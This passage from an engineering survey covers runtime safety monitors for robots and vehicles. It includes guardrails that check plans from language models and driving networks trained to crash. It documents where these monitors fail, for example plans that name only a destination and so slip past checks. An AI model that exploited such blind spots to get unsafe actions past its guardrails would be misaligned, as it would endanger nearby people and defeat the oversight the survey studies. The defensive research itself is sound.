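The researchers wrote one valid mission, in which the rover drove to specified points, took photographs and communicated with an orbiter. They then made 300 faulty versions by randomly deleting, adding or reordering requests. The program that executes missions rejected seven as obviously faulty. The researchers ran the remaining 293 on a simulated robot, since a real one might have behaved dangerously. A separate program then checked the recorded requests and replies to see whether the software had stopped the requests that broke a rule and let the others through.

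They compared three versions of the software. An established version had protection for only two of the four families. A preliminary version built with BIP was supposed to cover all four, and a later BIP version included corrections based on the tests.

| Version | Correct reactions when a rule required action | Rule on completing earlier activities | Rule on activities that must not overlap | Runs with no hang and no wrong decision |
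| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Established | 93.1% | 0% | 0% | 74.1% |
| Preliminary BIP | 96.3% | 0% | 100% | 72.7% |
| Later BIP | 99.7% | 99.4% | 100% | 95.9% |

The overall rates in the first column of figures do not show when a monitor never enforced a particular rule. The preliminary BIP version reacted correctly 96.3 percent of the time, yet it never enforced the rule about completing earlier activities, because its developers had accidentally left out the connector that carried the check. The tests revealed the omission only because they sent requests in the wrong order.

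The later version hung in one run. Powell and colleagues traced the hang to a defect in the program that translated the BIP model into code. Engineers had formally proved properties of the model, but the translated code did not match it.

Eleven other runs of the later version appeared to contain missed violations. The researchers examined them by hand and concluded that the software had acted correctly and the test results were wrong. When two messages occur almost together, an outside observer can record them in a different order than the software handled them. Powell and colleagues point out that the same effect could make an unsafe decision look correct, and nobody would have a reason to investigate it. They recommend observing the software's internal events more closely in extremely critical systems.

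The experiment tested whether the software applied its 21 rules, not whether those rules were enough to keep the rover and people near it safe.

### Waiting for an answer

A monitor that holds every command while checking it also delays useful commands, such as braking. If the check takes 200 ms, a delivery robot moving at 1 m/s travels another 20 cm before its motors receive the braking command. One remedy is to pass braking commands immediately and check only commands that could increase the danger, although braking can itself be dangerous if another vehicle is close behind.

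Delay is hardest to control when the monitor runs on a distant computer. *Digital Twin Enabled Runtime Verification for Autonomous Mobile Robots under Uncertainty* (Betzer, Boudjadar and colleagues, 2024) presents such a monitor for the TurtleBot3 Burger, a small two-wheeled robot. It uses a digital twin, a computer model that tracks the state of a physical machine using data from that machine. The twin runs in the cloud because the robot's own computer is too weak for the heavier checks.

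In their design, the robot senses its surroundings and computes a command but does not execute it. It sends the command to the twin, along with its lidar readings and its expected and actual speeds. The twin checks three properties:

- The robot can brake before it reaches the nearest obstacle ahead.
- Its actual speed is close to the speed its wheels should produce.
- No single lidar reading differs sharply from its neighbours, which would suggest dust or a sensor error.

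The robot executes the command if it passes the twin's check. Otherwise, the robot takes new measurements and computes the command again, and may well get the same result if little has changed.

By the time an approval arrives, the measurements behind it are out of date. If a person walks towards the delivery robot at 1.6 m/s while it travels at 1 m/s, a delay of 200 ms brings them 52 cm closer together. A remote monitor must add that distance to its safety margin, and it needs a rule for what the robot does when no answer comes. Stopping would be safe in most places on a pavement, but the robot would then stop every time the network connection dropped.

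Betzer and colleagues did not measure the delay, and they list reducing it as future work. Their published configuration sends messages through a public internet test server with no guaranteed response time. They also did not test the braking property. Their experiment used only the speed check, on a robot driving over a yoga mat with objects underneath. The robot got stuck on the bumps without the monitor. When the monitor was running, the twin detected that the robot was moving too slowly and requested a higher speed, which carried it over. The mean squared difference between expected and actual speed fell from 0.0017 to 0.0010, about 41 percent. This is evidence that a remote monitor can improve driving on rough ground, but it does not show that one can approve commands quickly enough to prevent a collision.

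### The command that never comes

Even a monitor that meets every condition for interception cannot protect against a controller that makes no request. In *Kernels for Safety?*, Rushby (1989) asked whether a security kernel could also guarantee safety. He concluded that it can rule out certain faults of commission, in which the system does something harmful, but not faults of omission, in which the system fails to do something necessary.

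The reason is visible in the condition that such a kernel must satisfy, which Ammann gives as:

∀α ∈ op\*: *P*(α)

Here op is the set of operations that the software can perform, inside or outside the kernel. The set op\* contains every sequence of those operations, α is one such sequence, and *P* is the safety property. The formula means that *P* must hold whatever the controller does, in any order.

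"The robot never accepts a command above 1 m/s near a person" can satisfy this condition, because the monitor blocks the only operation that would break it. The condition fails for "The robot brakes when a person steps in front of it", because op\* includes sequences in which the controller never requests braking, and blocking operations cannot add that request.

Ammann also requires the kernel to control every variable in *P*. The delivery robot's monitor controls the speed that reaches the motors, but not where the pedestrian walks. A guarantee that the robot and the pedestrian will never touch therefore needs assumptions about how people move, like those in the machinery standards.

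Suppose the delivery robot is travelling at 1 m/s when its planner freezes, and the motors keep following their last command. A pedestrian steps out 1.2 m ahead. The planner sends no new commands, so an interceptor that only filters messages has nothing to block. The robot hits the pedestrian 1.2 s later without slowing. A black-box monitor with its own scanner and brakes would have stopped the robot in time.

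Engineers can turn some errors of omission into errors of commission, which a monitor can block, by making permission to move expire. If the motors stop unless they receive a newly approved request every 0.2 s, the robot halts when its planner freezes. A planner that is still running but fails to notice the pedestrian has to keep requesting 1 m/s, and the monitor can refuse the next request. This works only where stopping is safe, and it may not be safe in the middle of a road crossing.

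Other duties require the monitor to act on its own. In *Generalized Implementation of Software Safety Policies*, Knight and Wika collected 42 safety rules for an experimental brain surgery device, which uses electromagnets to steer a small magnet through the patient's brain, and 43 for a research reactor at the University of Virginia.

Some safety requirements are prohibitions that a filter can enforce. The surgical device must not request a coil current outside the range −100 to 100 A, and its X-ray source must stay off for at least 0.2 s before switching on again. Other requirements call for an action. If the magnet moves faster than 2 mm/s, the coil currents must go to zero. If the reactor's power exceeds 125 percent of the maximum, the control rods must drop into the core. Software must also adjust the regulating rod at least once per second, regardless of the reactor's power.

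To enforce rules that require action, a monitor needs a clock, its own measurements or access to the controller's, and authority to issue commands without waiting for a request. Knight and Wika planned a kernel that would control access to all the devices, but they limited it to six of their twelve categories of rules. Adding the other six would have brought smaller benefits and made the kernel slower, more expensive and harder to check.

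### Overriding agents trained to drive

If a controller must choose an action at regular intervals, the monitor has a chance to substitute braking each time. Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues tested this arrangement in 2025 in *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, using neural networks trained to drive a simulated car. Once or twice per simulated second, the network chose to speed up, slow down, change lane to the left or right, or do nothing. The enforcer received each choice before the car acted on it and could replace it. "Do nothing" also counted as a request, so the enforcer could replace it with braking when the network failed to brake.

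Bombarda and colleagues' enforcer is a white-box monitor because it reads and replaces command requests, although they call it black-box because it does not examine the network's inner workings.

Its main rule compares the gap to the car in front with a safe distance:

*d* = *D* − *v*f²/(2*b*f)

*D* is the worst-case braking distance from the delivery robot example, calculated with the car's values and with the time between decisions as the reaction time. The second term accounts for the distance the front car still travels while braking to a stop, where *v*f is its speed and *b*f its hardest braking. If *d* is negative, the enforcer uses zero.

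The researchers tried four sets of rules. "Super safe" assumed that the controlled car was at its top speed and the front car was stationary. "Safe distance" used the measured speeds. A third set also made the car speed up when the gap was large, and a fourth, for a three-lane road, moved the car into the lane on its right when that lane was free.

Two kinds of network drove the car: ordinary ones, trained with penalties for collisions and rewards for speed and keeping right, and adversarial ones, trained with rewards for crashing. Each row of the table covers 100 runs of up to 100 simulated seconds, half with one decision per second and half with two. The distances and replacement rates are averages for only the runs with one decision per second.

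| Road and network | Enforcer's rules | Crashes in 100 runs | Distance (km) | Decisions replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One lane, ordinary | None | 0 | 0.97 | – |
| One lane, ordinary | Super safe | 0 | 0.08 | 15% |
| One lane, ordinary | Safe distance | 0 | 0.89 | 21% |
| One lane, ordinary | Safe distance and speeding up | 0 | 1.44 | 40% |
| One lane, adversarial | None | 100 | 0.08 | – |
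| One lane, adversarial | Super safe | 0 | 1.34 | 63% |
| One lane, adversarial | Safe distance | 0 | 1.47 | 51% |
| One lane, adversarial | Safe distance and speeding up | 0 | 1.47 | 51% |
| Three lanes, ordinary | None | 10 | 1.97 | – |
| Three lanes, ordinary | All, including keeping right | 0 | 2.01 | 49% |
| Three lanes, adversarial | None | 100 | 0.35 | – |
| Three lanes, adversarial | All, including keeping right | 1 | 1.97 | 50% |

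The cars crashed 210 times in 400 runs without the enforcer and once in 800 runs with it. Networks that had learned to crash accounted for 200 of the 210 crashes, and they are a good test of whether the enforcer can control a hostile driver. For the ordinary networks, the relevant comparison is the three-lane road, where crashes fell from 10 in 100 runs to none.

On one lane, the ordinary network had no crashes even without the super-safe rules, and adding them cut the distance driven from 0.97 to 0.08 km. The rules made the car fall so far behind the traffic that no other car was in view. The enforcer then switched off, and the network slowed to a stop. This failure to drive on was also an omission. The rule that requires the car to speed up corrected it in many cases, but replaced 40 percent of the network's decisions.

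The command that a monitor substitutes can also be unsafe. On the three-lane road, when the gap ahead was too small and the right lane was free, the enforcer moved the car into that lane instead of braking. It counted the lane as free if it detected no vehicle ahead there, but it had no data on vehicles behind. It also did not check requests during lane changes.

Before the simulations, Bombarda and colleagues used a model checker to verify the enforcer's rules, including that it orders the car to slow down whenever the gap is at or below the safe distance. This proves that the enforcer responds correctly to the gap it receives, but not that its data include the car in front.

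The enforcer was fast enough for the simulation. In the slowest configuration, it added 6.07 s of computing time to a run of 200 decisions, or about 30 ms per decision, and decisions were 500 ms apart. The 30 ms figure is an average on a laptop-class processor, but a real car would need a limit on the longest delay.

The only crash with the enforcer happened on the three-lane road with an adversarial network and one decision per second. The simulation supplied data on only the four nearest vehicles ahead, and none of these was the car ahead in the enforcer's own lane. The enforcer received no data on that car until its own vehicle overtook one of the four, and by then it was too late to brake. Bombarda and colleagues found no crashes in 100 runs with two decisions per second and concluded that faster decisions had solved the problem, but the difference between one crash in 50 runs and none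 in 100 is too small to show that. With faster decisions, the enforcer still receives data on only four vehicles, although it can brake sooner once the hidden car appears in the data.

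## How much time and freedom of movement command access gains

The highway enforcer that Bombarda and colleagues tested could replace any of the network's decisions, yet its safe distance still included room for full acceleration until the next decision. A monitor that accounts for the requested action can let a machine come closer before intervening.

### Two rules for intervening

Let *x* be the robot's state, here its speed and distance to the obstacle, and let *u* be a command. The function *f*(*x*, *u*) gives the state at the end of the reaction time if the motors carry out *u* until then. *R* is the set of recoverable states, from which full braking stops the robot before it reaches the obstacle. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines recoverable states more generally, as those from which a verified backup controller can keep the system safe from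 then on.

A monitor without access to commands must allow for every command in *U*, the set of commands that the motors can carry out:

brake if *f*(*x*, *u*) ∉ *R* for any *u* in *U*

An interceptor applies the same test to one command, the one that the controller has requested:

refuse *u* if *f*(*x*, *u*) ∉ *R*

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* also gives a common shortcut for the first rule. Engineers calculate the most the state can change in one time step, shrink *R* by that margin, and have the monitor intervene as soon as the state leaves the smaller set. The delivery robot's 1.03 m is a boundary of this kind.

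The second rule works only if the system can still do something safe after a refusal. *A Safety Monitoring Concept for Fully Automated Driving* (Kojchev, Klintberg and Fredriksson, 2020) describes a monitor for heavy vehicles that approves the planner's input only if a safe manoeuvre will still exist at the next decision point. Otherwise the vehicle carries out the manoeuvre that the monitor verified at the previous one. A vehicle that starts with a safe manoeuvre available therefore always has one, as long as the model of its motion is right.

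### From 1.03 m to 0.55 m

Without command access, the monitor must start braking the delivery robot 1.03 m from a standing pedestrian, in case the robot accelerates fully before the brakes grip. A monitor that intercepts commands can block every acceleration, so at 1 m/s the robot travels at most 0.30 m before the brakes grip and another 0.25 m while braking. This monitor can therefore wait until the robot is 0.55 m from the pedestrian before it brakes.

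Suppose the robot is 0.8 m from the pedestrian and still travelling at 1 m/s. The table applies the second rule to three requests.

| Request | Speed after 0.3 s | Distance left | Braking distance | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 1.6 m/s | 0.41 m | 0.64 m | Refuse |
| Accelerate at 1 m/s² | 1.3 m/s | 0.46 m | 0.42 m | Approve |
| Keep to 1 m/s | 1.0 m/s | 0.50 m | 0.25 m | Approve |

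The monitor rejects the first request, and the robot keeps rolling at 1 m/s. A black-box monitor would have started braking 23 cm earlier, even if the planner would have kept the robot's speed constant.

The 0.48 m difference between the two distances gives the robot almost half a second more at walking pace, during which the pedestrian may step aside. It also lets the robot move faster in tight spaces. With 0.55 m of clear space ahead, the first rule allows only 0.51 m/s. That rule requires 0.18 m of clear space even at rest, so a robot standing 10 cm from a wall must keep its brakes on and cannot back away. An interceptor can release the brakes and block only the commands that would drive the robot forward.

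The gain doubles if the pedestrian is walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s. The robot now stops in 0.8 s rather than 1.1 s, so the person covers 1.28 m rather than 1.76 m before it stops. With the same 5 cm allowance for measurement error, the separation distance falls from 2.84 m to 1.88 m.

A designer can get some of this gain without command access. Limiting the motors to 0.5 m/s² cuts the distance a black-box monitor needs to 0.65 m, although the robot then speeds up slowly. Without that limit, a black-box monitor that reacts in 0.1 s needs only 0.47 m, less than an interceptor that reacts in 0.3 s. An interceptor that reacted in 0.1 s would need 0.35 m, so command access would save just 12 cm. Command access helps most on machines with strong motors and slow brakes.

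### When the motors do more than the monitor approved

The 0.55 m is enough only if the motors carry out the command the monitor approved. Suppose the robot is 0.55 m from the pedestrian, the last approved command is to keep to 1 m/s, and a short circuit in the motor drive applies full power. The monitor commands the brakes immediately, but by the time they engage, the robot has covered 0.39 m and is travelling at 1.6 m/s. It now needs 0.64 m to stop and has 0.16 m left, so it hits the pedestrian at about 1.4 m/s, faster than it was moving when the monitor intervened.

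The command messages would have given no warning of a runaway drive, because no program requested the acceleration. The 0.3 s reaction time would start only when the monitor's speed sensor registered the acceleration, so the interceptor needs the full 1.03 m to stop the drive in time.

Engineers can also choose a distance in between. Kojchev and colleagues add a disturbance *w* to the prediction and require the vehicle to remain recoverable for every *w* in a set *W*, which can include errors in the model. If the delivery robot's motors may exceed the approved acceleration by up to 0.2 m/s², the distance rises from 0.55 m to 0.59 m. If *W* includes full acceleration, the distance is 1.03 m again. Choosing *W* is hard because, as Kojchev and colleagues acknowledge, validating a model of the vehicle is not trivial. They tested their method only in simulation, with a vehicle travelling at 70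 km/h on a highway without other traffic.

### Switching to a backup controller

Braking is a sufficient fallback for a robot on a pavement, but a drone cannot safely cut its motors in flight, so it needs a second controller that can fly it to safety. The Simplex architecture pairs an unverified high-performance controller with a verified, more cautious one, and a decision module switches between them.

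Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, present a programming framework for building such pairs and use it on a surveillance drone. At intervals of Δ, the decision module considers every state that the drone could reach from its present state *s* within 2Δ. It hands control to the safe controller if

Reach(*s*, \*, 2Δ) ⊄ *φ*safe

The asterisk stands for any sequence of commands, and *φ*safe is the set of safe states. The condition holds if even one reachable state lies outside that set. The module looks two periods ahead so that the safe controller is certain to run at least once before the drone can leave the safe set. In the example program Δ is 150 ms, so the module looks 0.3 s ahead, which equals the delivery robot's reaction time.

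SOTER's decision module is on the command path, because it enables one controller's output and disables the other's. But its rule does not use what the unverified controller has requested, so the module has to be as cautious as a black-box monitor. Desai and colleagues chose this deliberately. Their proof relies only on the set of outputs the unverified controller can produce, so developers can replace that controller without redoing the proof. They note that reasoning about the controller's actual behaviour would be more precise.

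The same rule can protect a quantity that changes slowly. For the drone's battery, the module switches to a landing controller if

*b* − *c*\* < *L*

where *b* is the present charge, *c*\* the most that any commands could use up in 2Δ, and *L* the charge needed to land from the greatest height the drone reaches.

The drone took an average of 10 s to complete a test course with only the unverified controller, which could let it hit obstacles. It averaged 24 s with only the safe controller and 14 s with SOTER switching between the two. In 104 hours of simulated flight, the unverified controller flew the drone more than 96 percent of the time, and the safe controller averted 109 potential failures.

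The drone also crashed 34 times, about once every three hours. In each case the decision module had switched correctly, but the computer ran the safe controller too late. The proof assumes that every program runs on schedule, which the operating system did not guarantee. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system would prevent these crashes, but they had not yet tried one. The proof also relies on accurate estimates of the drone's position and speed, and the simulated city had no wind or moving obstacles.

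Other versions of Simplex use the requested command. The switching logic in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) predicts the state one step ahead from the high-performance controller's actual output, and switches to the backup controller if that state is outside the safe region. The backup controller then keeps control for a minimum time so that it can stabilise the machine. Without this wait, a delivery robot near the boundary could brake, release and brake again several times a second. SOTER addresses the same problem by returning control only from a smaller set of states, from which no command could cause danger within 2Δ.

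### Changing the command as little as possible

A switch discards the whole command, even if a small change would have made it safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to the field, contrasts it with filters that intervene gradually. One widely used kind relies on a control barrier function *h*(*x*), which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. For the delivery robot at a distance *d* from an obstacle, a suitable function is the distance it has in reserve:

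*h* = *d* − *vT* − *v*²/(2*b*)

At 1 m/s this is *d* − 0.55 m. The filter then selects the acceleration *u* closest to the requested one, *u*req, that does not use up the reserve too quickly:

minimise (*u* − *u*req)² subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

The positive constant *α* sets how fast the reserve may shrink. The limit tightens as *h* gets smaller, and when *h* reaches zero the reserve may not shrink at all. Working out d*h*/d*t* for the delivery robot turns the condition into an upper limit on acceleration:

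*u* ≤ (*αh* − *v*)/(*T* + *v*/*b*)

If *α* is 4 per second and the planner keeps requesting 2 m/s² while the robot travels at 1 m/s, the filter lowers the request to 1.5 m/s² at 1.1 m from the pedestrian. At 0.8 m it allows no acceleration, at 0.7 m it slows the robot at 0.5 m/s², and at 0.55 m it slows it at 1.25 m/s². The robot starts to slow down earlier than it would under a simple refusal rule, but it avoids a sudden stop. With a larger *α*, the robot would keep its speed for longer and then brake harder.

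The formula assumes that the filter updates continuously and that the motors carry out its commands, so the filter can't stop a runaway drive either. Finding *h* is much harder for most machines than for a robot driving in a straight line. Kojchev and colleagues call this the main difficulty of the approach and say that computing barrier functions for general classes of systems remains an open problem.

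*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) adds that safety filters can chatter, meaning the corrected command flips rapidly back and forth. It recommends Simplex for machines with little computing power, because blending two controllers' commands is hard to certify and calculating reachable states during operation takes time. A designer of a passenger shuttle might still prefer a filter, since repeated hard braking can knock standing passengers over.

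### Intercepting a plan or a motor command

So far the monitor has checked commands a fraction of a second before they take effect. It could also check the plan that will produce those commands. The table shows the effect for the delivery robot at 1 m/s.

| What the monitor checks | Warning | What can still go differently |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A plan for the next 60 m | Up to 60 s | People move, the planner changes its mind, or the robot takes another route |
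| The next waypoint, 2 m ahead | Up to 2 s | The robot swerves or changes speed on the way |
| A motor command | Milliseconds | The motors or wheels do not respond as expected |

A minute's warning leaves time for a better response than braking. If the plan leads through a school entrance at closing time, the planner can choose another street so that the robot never has to stop. Some hazards can also be detected only from the plan. For example, a monitor cannot tell from a single motor command that the battery will run out before the robot gets home.

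*SOTER on ROS* (Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues, 2020) moved SOTER's switching rule up to this level. Here Δ is a number of waypoints rather than a time. In a simulated delivery task with two small robots, the decision module checks whether, over the next Δ waypoints, the battery will last, the robot will leave its permitted area, or it will collide with the other robot. If a collision is expected, the safe controller makes one robot wait. In a separate test, a drone stayed further from the walls when it looked two waypoints ahead than when it looked only one ahead. Looking further ahead therefore restricts movement somewhat, because the monitor reacts to places the machine may never reach.

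The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that changes in the scene can invalidate a plan after it has passed a check, and suggests shorter plans and a new check at each step. Even an up-to-date plan may leave out what makes it dangerous, because many risks depend on where objects are, who is present and how the workspace is laid out, according to *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026).

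A robot can also follow a plan exactly and still do something the plan does not mention. *GARV* (Das, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that is told to go to a hall and forbidden to enter a construction area. Its plan, the single action "goto(hall)", passes the check even though the shortest route runs through the construction area.

To fix this, they expand each action into the places the robot will pass through and check those. In 12 test cases they built around this problem, the ordinary plan check accepted every plan and the expanded check rejected every one. All 14 safe plans still passed. The monitor's check took about 0.5 ms for the original plans and 0.7 ms for the expanded ones, not counting the time to work out the route.

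If the navigation software can choose between several routes, the monitor has to check them all. In one case, two routes were equally short and only one was safe, so checking just the route the software was expected to take would have given false confidence. Das and colleagues used fixed maps and no physical robot. On a real pavement, even checking every route would be unreliable if the map omitted new roadworks.

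### Guardrails for robots directed by language models

Plan checks matter more now that many robots get their plans from language models, which can turn an instruction such as "tidy the kitchen" into a list of actions. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which checks such a plan before the robot carries it out.

The designer gives RoboGuard general rules, such as not to harm anyone and to avoid hazardous areas. A separate language model, which does not receive the user's instructions, applies the rules to the robot's current map and writes the result in temporal logic. For example, the formula "Always not goto(C)" forbids the robot from entering area C. A conventional program then checks the planned actions against these formulas. If the plan breaks any of them, RoboGuard replaces it with behaviour that satisfies them all.

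In worst-case tests, RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans the robot carried out from over 92 percent to below 3 percent. It did not block any of the harmless tasks, although there were only ten. Ravichandran and colleagues ran most of the tests in simulation and repeated some on a wheeled robot.

The proof behind RoboGuard covers only the last step, so it guarantees that a plan satisfies the formulas but not that the formulas are complete. The formulas can refer only to what is on the map. In one test the map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard had no rule about approaching people. It added one when the robot discovered a person.

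Das and colleagues also tested RoboGuard's checker on plans from the same language-model planner. It gave verdicts on nine plans and wrongly accepted two, both for trips to a laboratory that the robot could reach only through a forbidden construction area. The checker had the correct rule, but the plans named only the destination. Five other plans produced errors because the planner and the checker used different formats.

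*RoboSafe* (2025) tests a similar guardrail on simulated household tasks, with GPT-4o directing the robots. Before each action, another model examines the scene and writes short checks in code. For example, before the robot turns on a microwave, a check might confirm that there is no metal fork inside. The table compares RoboSafe with two earlier guardrails. ThinkSafe uses a model to judge each action, and AgentSpec uses fixed rules written by people.

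| Guardrail | Hazardous tasks carried out | Harmless tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 84.1% | 96.2% |
| AgentSpec | 66.2% | 91.2% |
| ThinkSafe | 7.6% | 24.1% |
| RoboSafe | 4.8% | 89.0% |

ThinkSafe stopped hazards almost as well as RoboSafe, but it also prevented the robot from finishing three out of four harmless tasks, which would make a household robot nearly useless. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports the same side effect from research on software agents, where blocking unsafe actions can also block the task.

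RoboSafe did less well when the danger came from something the robot failed to do, such as turning off a stove. It can insert the missing action into the plan, which raised the share of long-task plans that were both safe and complete from 10 to 37 percent.

A guardrail also has to finish its check before the planned action begins. *EMBGuard* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) trained two small models to compare each proposed action with a camera image, which takes 0.5 to 0.7 s. In 0.7 s the delivery robot travels 0.7 m, which is more than the distance at which an interceptor must brake. Such a model can check a step before it begins, but is too slow to check the motor commands within it.

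Accuracy is a bigger obstacle. On photographs of real scenes, the better of the two models correctly judged whether an action was risky in 54 percent of cases. People were right 86 percent of the time on a sample of the same scenes. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger general-purpose model, was right in 58 percent of cases but classed 83 percent of the harmless scenes as risky.

Fixed rules are far quicker. *SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) checks household plans with about 250 lines of code in 0.008 ms per plan. Its rules test whether each action is possible, for example whether the robot has opened the fridge before reaching for the potato inside. This prevents failed actions, but such rules would not stop a robot from watering a plant above a power strip.

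Some robots no longer produce readable steps for a guardrail to check. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how language models first chose among a robot's ready-made skills, then wrote programs for it, and in 2026 began to issue low-level commands directly. Choi and colleagues say that their guardrail, which works on actions described in words, does not extend directly to continuous motor control. The monitor for a robot controlled this way may have only the motor commands to check, and milliseconds in which to check them.

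## Shared sensor data and the faults that deceive both controller and monitor

The interceptor that lets the delivery robot come within 0.55 m of a pedestrian needs measurements of the robot's speed and its distance from the pedestrian. It can take both from the controller's scanner and wheel-speed sensors. But a wrong reading can then lead the controller to request a dangerous command and the interceptor to approve it.

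### What a borrowed reading depends on

Reusing the controller's data saves the cost, weight and wiring of extra sensors, and the data are often richer. A small safety scanner measures distances in one plane, while the controller may combine lidar, cameras and a map to tell a pedestrian from a lamp post and estimate which way the pedestrian is walking. A monitor that reads the controller's list of detected pedestrians gets these results in one message.

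Several components handle the data before that message reaches the monitor, and a fault in any of them can make the message wrong. The table lists these components for the delivery robot. The tap is where the monitor reads the data.

| What the monitor depends on | Example of a fault | Effect on controller and monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The sensor | Mud covers part of the scanner's window | Both miss a pedestrian in that direction |
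| The driver, a program that turns the sensor's signal into measurements | After an update, it reports half the true wheel speed | Both underestimate the speed |
| The message path | A busy network delays scans | Both work from old positions |
| The clock | The computer stamps each scan with its arrival time, not the time of measurement | Both treat an old scan as new |
| Processing before the tap | A filter removes small groups of points as dust | A child's outstretched arm disappears from the data |

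Suppose the driver reports half the true speed. The controller's target is 1 m/s, so it accelerates until the reading is 1 m/s, but the robot is then moving at 2 m/s. The monitor enforces a limit of 1 m/s and detects no violation. If a pedestrian is standing ahead, the monitor starts braking at 0.55 m, the right distance for 1 m/s. At 2 m/s the robot needs 1.6 m to stop, and it reaches the pedestrian in less than 0.3 s, before the brakes take effect.

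A timing fault can matter as much. If a robot travelling at 1 m/s and a pedestrian walking at 1.6 m/s are heading straight towards each other, a scan that is 0.3 s older than its time stamp shows the pedestrian 78 cm farther away than they really are.

Designers can reduce the number of shared faults by having the monitor read data closer to the sensor. A monitor that reads raw scans does not depend on the program that recognises pedestrians, but it has to find obstacles itself. Processing faults can be serious even in carefully engineered systems. Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, cite the accident of an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia, in October 2008, which was caused by a poor algorithm for removing spikes from measurements of the angle at which the air met the wings. Airbus uses differently designed software channels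 in its flight controls, but this algorithm had no differently designed backup.

All these dependencies come on top of the assumption that the motors carry out the commands the monitor approves.

### Checking a shared sensor for errors

Woodman, Winfield and colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory designed a control system for personal robots in which the controller and the monitor share sensor data (*Building Safer Robots*, 2012). One software layer processes the readings and passes them to a control layer, which chooses actions, and a safety layer, which can slow or stop each motor. The safety layer consists of if-then rules, 22 of them for a test task in which a simulated robot sorted parts.

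Woodman and colleagues warn that sharing sensors creates a risk of common-cause failure. If the sensor used to regulate the robot's speed reads too low, the controller may speed up without the safety layer detecting it. They ask designers to look for every such dependency during the hazard analysis and to add duplicate or differently designed sensors where needed. A diagram of the connections helps designers find these dependencies. In their example, one of six sensors feeds five of the six safety rules and, through them, every motor. If that sensor stops working, the safety layer cannot evaluate those rules and the robot halts.

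A sensor that keeps working but gives wrong values is harder to deal with. The safety layer therefore takes several readings and calculates a confidence level:

*c* = 2*r* − *σ*/*n*

Here *r* is the confidence the safety rule requires, *n* is the number of readings and *σ* is their standard deviation. The robot may move only if *c* is at least *r*.

For example, suppose a rule requires a confidence *c* of at least 0.7 and takes four readings of a wall 1,000 mm away. If all four are the same, *c* is 1.4. If one of them is 980 mm, *σ* is 10 mm, *c* falls to −1.1 and the robot stops. In simulation, Woodman and colleagues injected two wrong distance readings 50 ms apart, and the confidence fell far enough to trigger the safety rule. They also simulated a complete sensor failure. The software detected the missing output and returned an error code, which also triggered the rule.

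The formula detects erratic readings but misses a sensor stuck on one value. Four identical wrong readings have a standard deviation of zero, so the formula gives them the highest possible confidence. Overheated scanners caused this kind of fault on the RoboX tour-guide robots. A check that each scan differs slightly from the last might have caught it, since real measurements nearly always contain some noise.

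Another common check rejects values that seem physically impossible, and it can make the opposite mistake of rejecting a correct reading. Littlewood and Rushby describe American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that stalled repeatedly in May 1997. A monitor on the aircraft treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign that a data bus, which carries messages between the electronic systems, had failed. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, but the monitor triggered a reset, and the instrument displays went blank for a while as the pilots tried to recover. The monitor worked as designed, but its designers had wrongly assumed that the aircraft could not roll that fast. An extreme reading alone is not enough to tell whether the sensor has failed or the aircraft is in trouble.

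A monitor can also share the controller's computer. In 20 trials, Woodman and colleagues measured an average delay of 218 ms between a person appearing in front of the robot and the safety layer restricting the motors. The rule required four detections at about 44 ms each, and other programs running at the same time caused the rest of the delay. Their robot moved at no more than 0.15 m/s and travelled about 3 cm in that time. At 1 m/s, the delivery robot would travel 22 cm, and further if a busy controller slowed the monitor down.

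### Reading messages on a vehicle's network

A monitor can read internal data without being part of the control software. In many vehicles, components exchange data over a CAN bus, a shared cable on which every device receives every message. A monitor connected to the cable can read the reported speed, the steering angle and the state of the brakes without sending anything.

*Runtime Monitoring for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* notes that safety-critical systems increasingly contain bought-in parts. A monitor that listens to the messages these parts send requires no extra code inside them. Researchers developed such a monitor for an autonomous research vehicle. It turns the latest messages into statements that are true or false, such as "the brake is on", and checks them against safety rules with time limits. A rule might require cruise control to switch off within half a second of the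 driver braking. The monitor reports a violation as soon as the messages establish one, which can be before the time limit runs out. When the researchers ran it on recordings of the vehicle's tests, it detected violations of several safety requirements.

These results show that network messages can contain enough information to detect real faults, but not that the messages are correct. A CAN message includes a checksum, a number calculated from its contents, so a receiver can reject a message that electrical interference has damaged. But if a device measures the wrong speed, it calculates a valid checksum for that wrong speed. The monitor also receives only what the devices send, so it cannot check the brake temperature if no device reports it.

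### The Autonomous Platform Demonstrator

Engineers at Carnegie Mellon University had to decide how far to rely on such messages when they designed a monitor for the Autonomous Platform Demonstrator, an unmanned ground vehicle with a target weight of 8,500 kg and target speed of 80 km/h. The monitor was meant to ensure that the vehicle stopped when its operator commanded it to and stayed below a speed limit the operator set (Wagner, Koopman and colleagues, 2009, *Building Safer UGVs with Run-time Safety Invariants*).

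The analysis began with the faults that could defeat these goals. The vehicle's controller might misread the message containing the speed limit, fail to store the limit or fail to apply it to its commands. The wheel controls might also malfunction. Any of these four faults can make the vehicle go too fast, so the monitor can cover them all with one check on the vehicle's speed, without determining which one occurred. The whole analysis produced four invariants.

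| The monitor stops the vehicle if | How the monitor detects this |
| --- | --- |
| The operator commands an emergency stop | It reads the data packets from the operator's interface |
| The operator's interface is inactive | Valid packets stop arriving |
| The vehicle controller is inactive | Valid driving commands stop arriving |
| The vehicle exceeds the operator's speed limit | It compares the limit in the packets with the reported wheel speeds |

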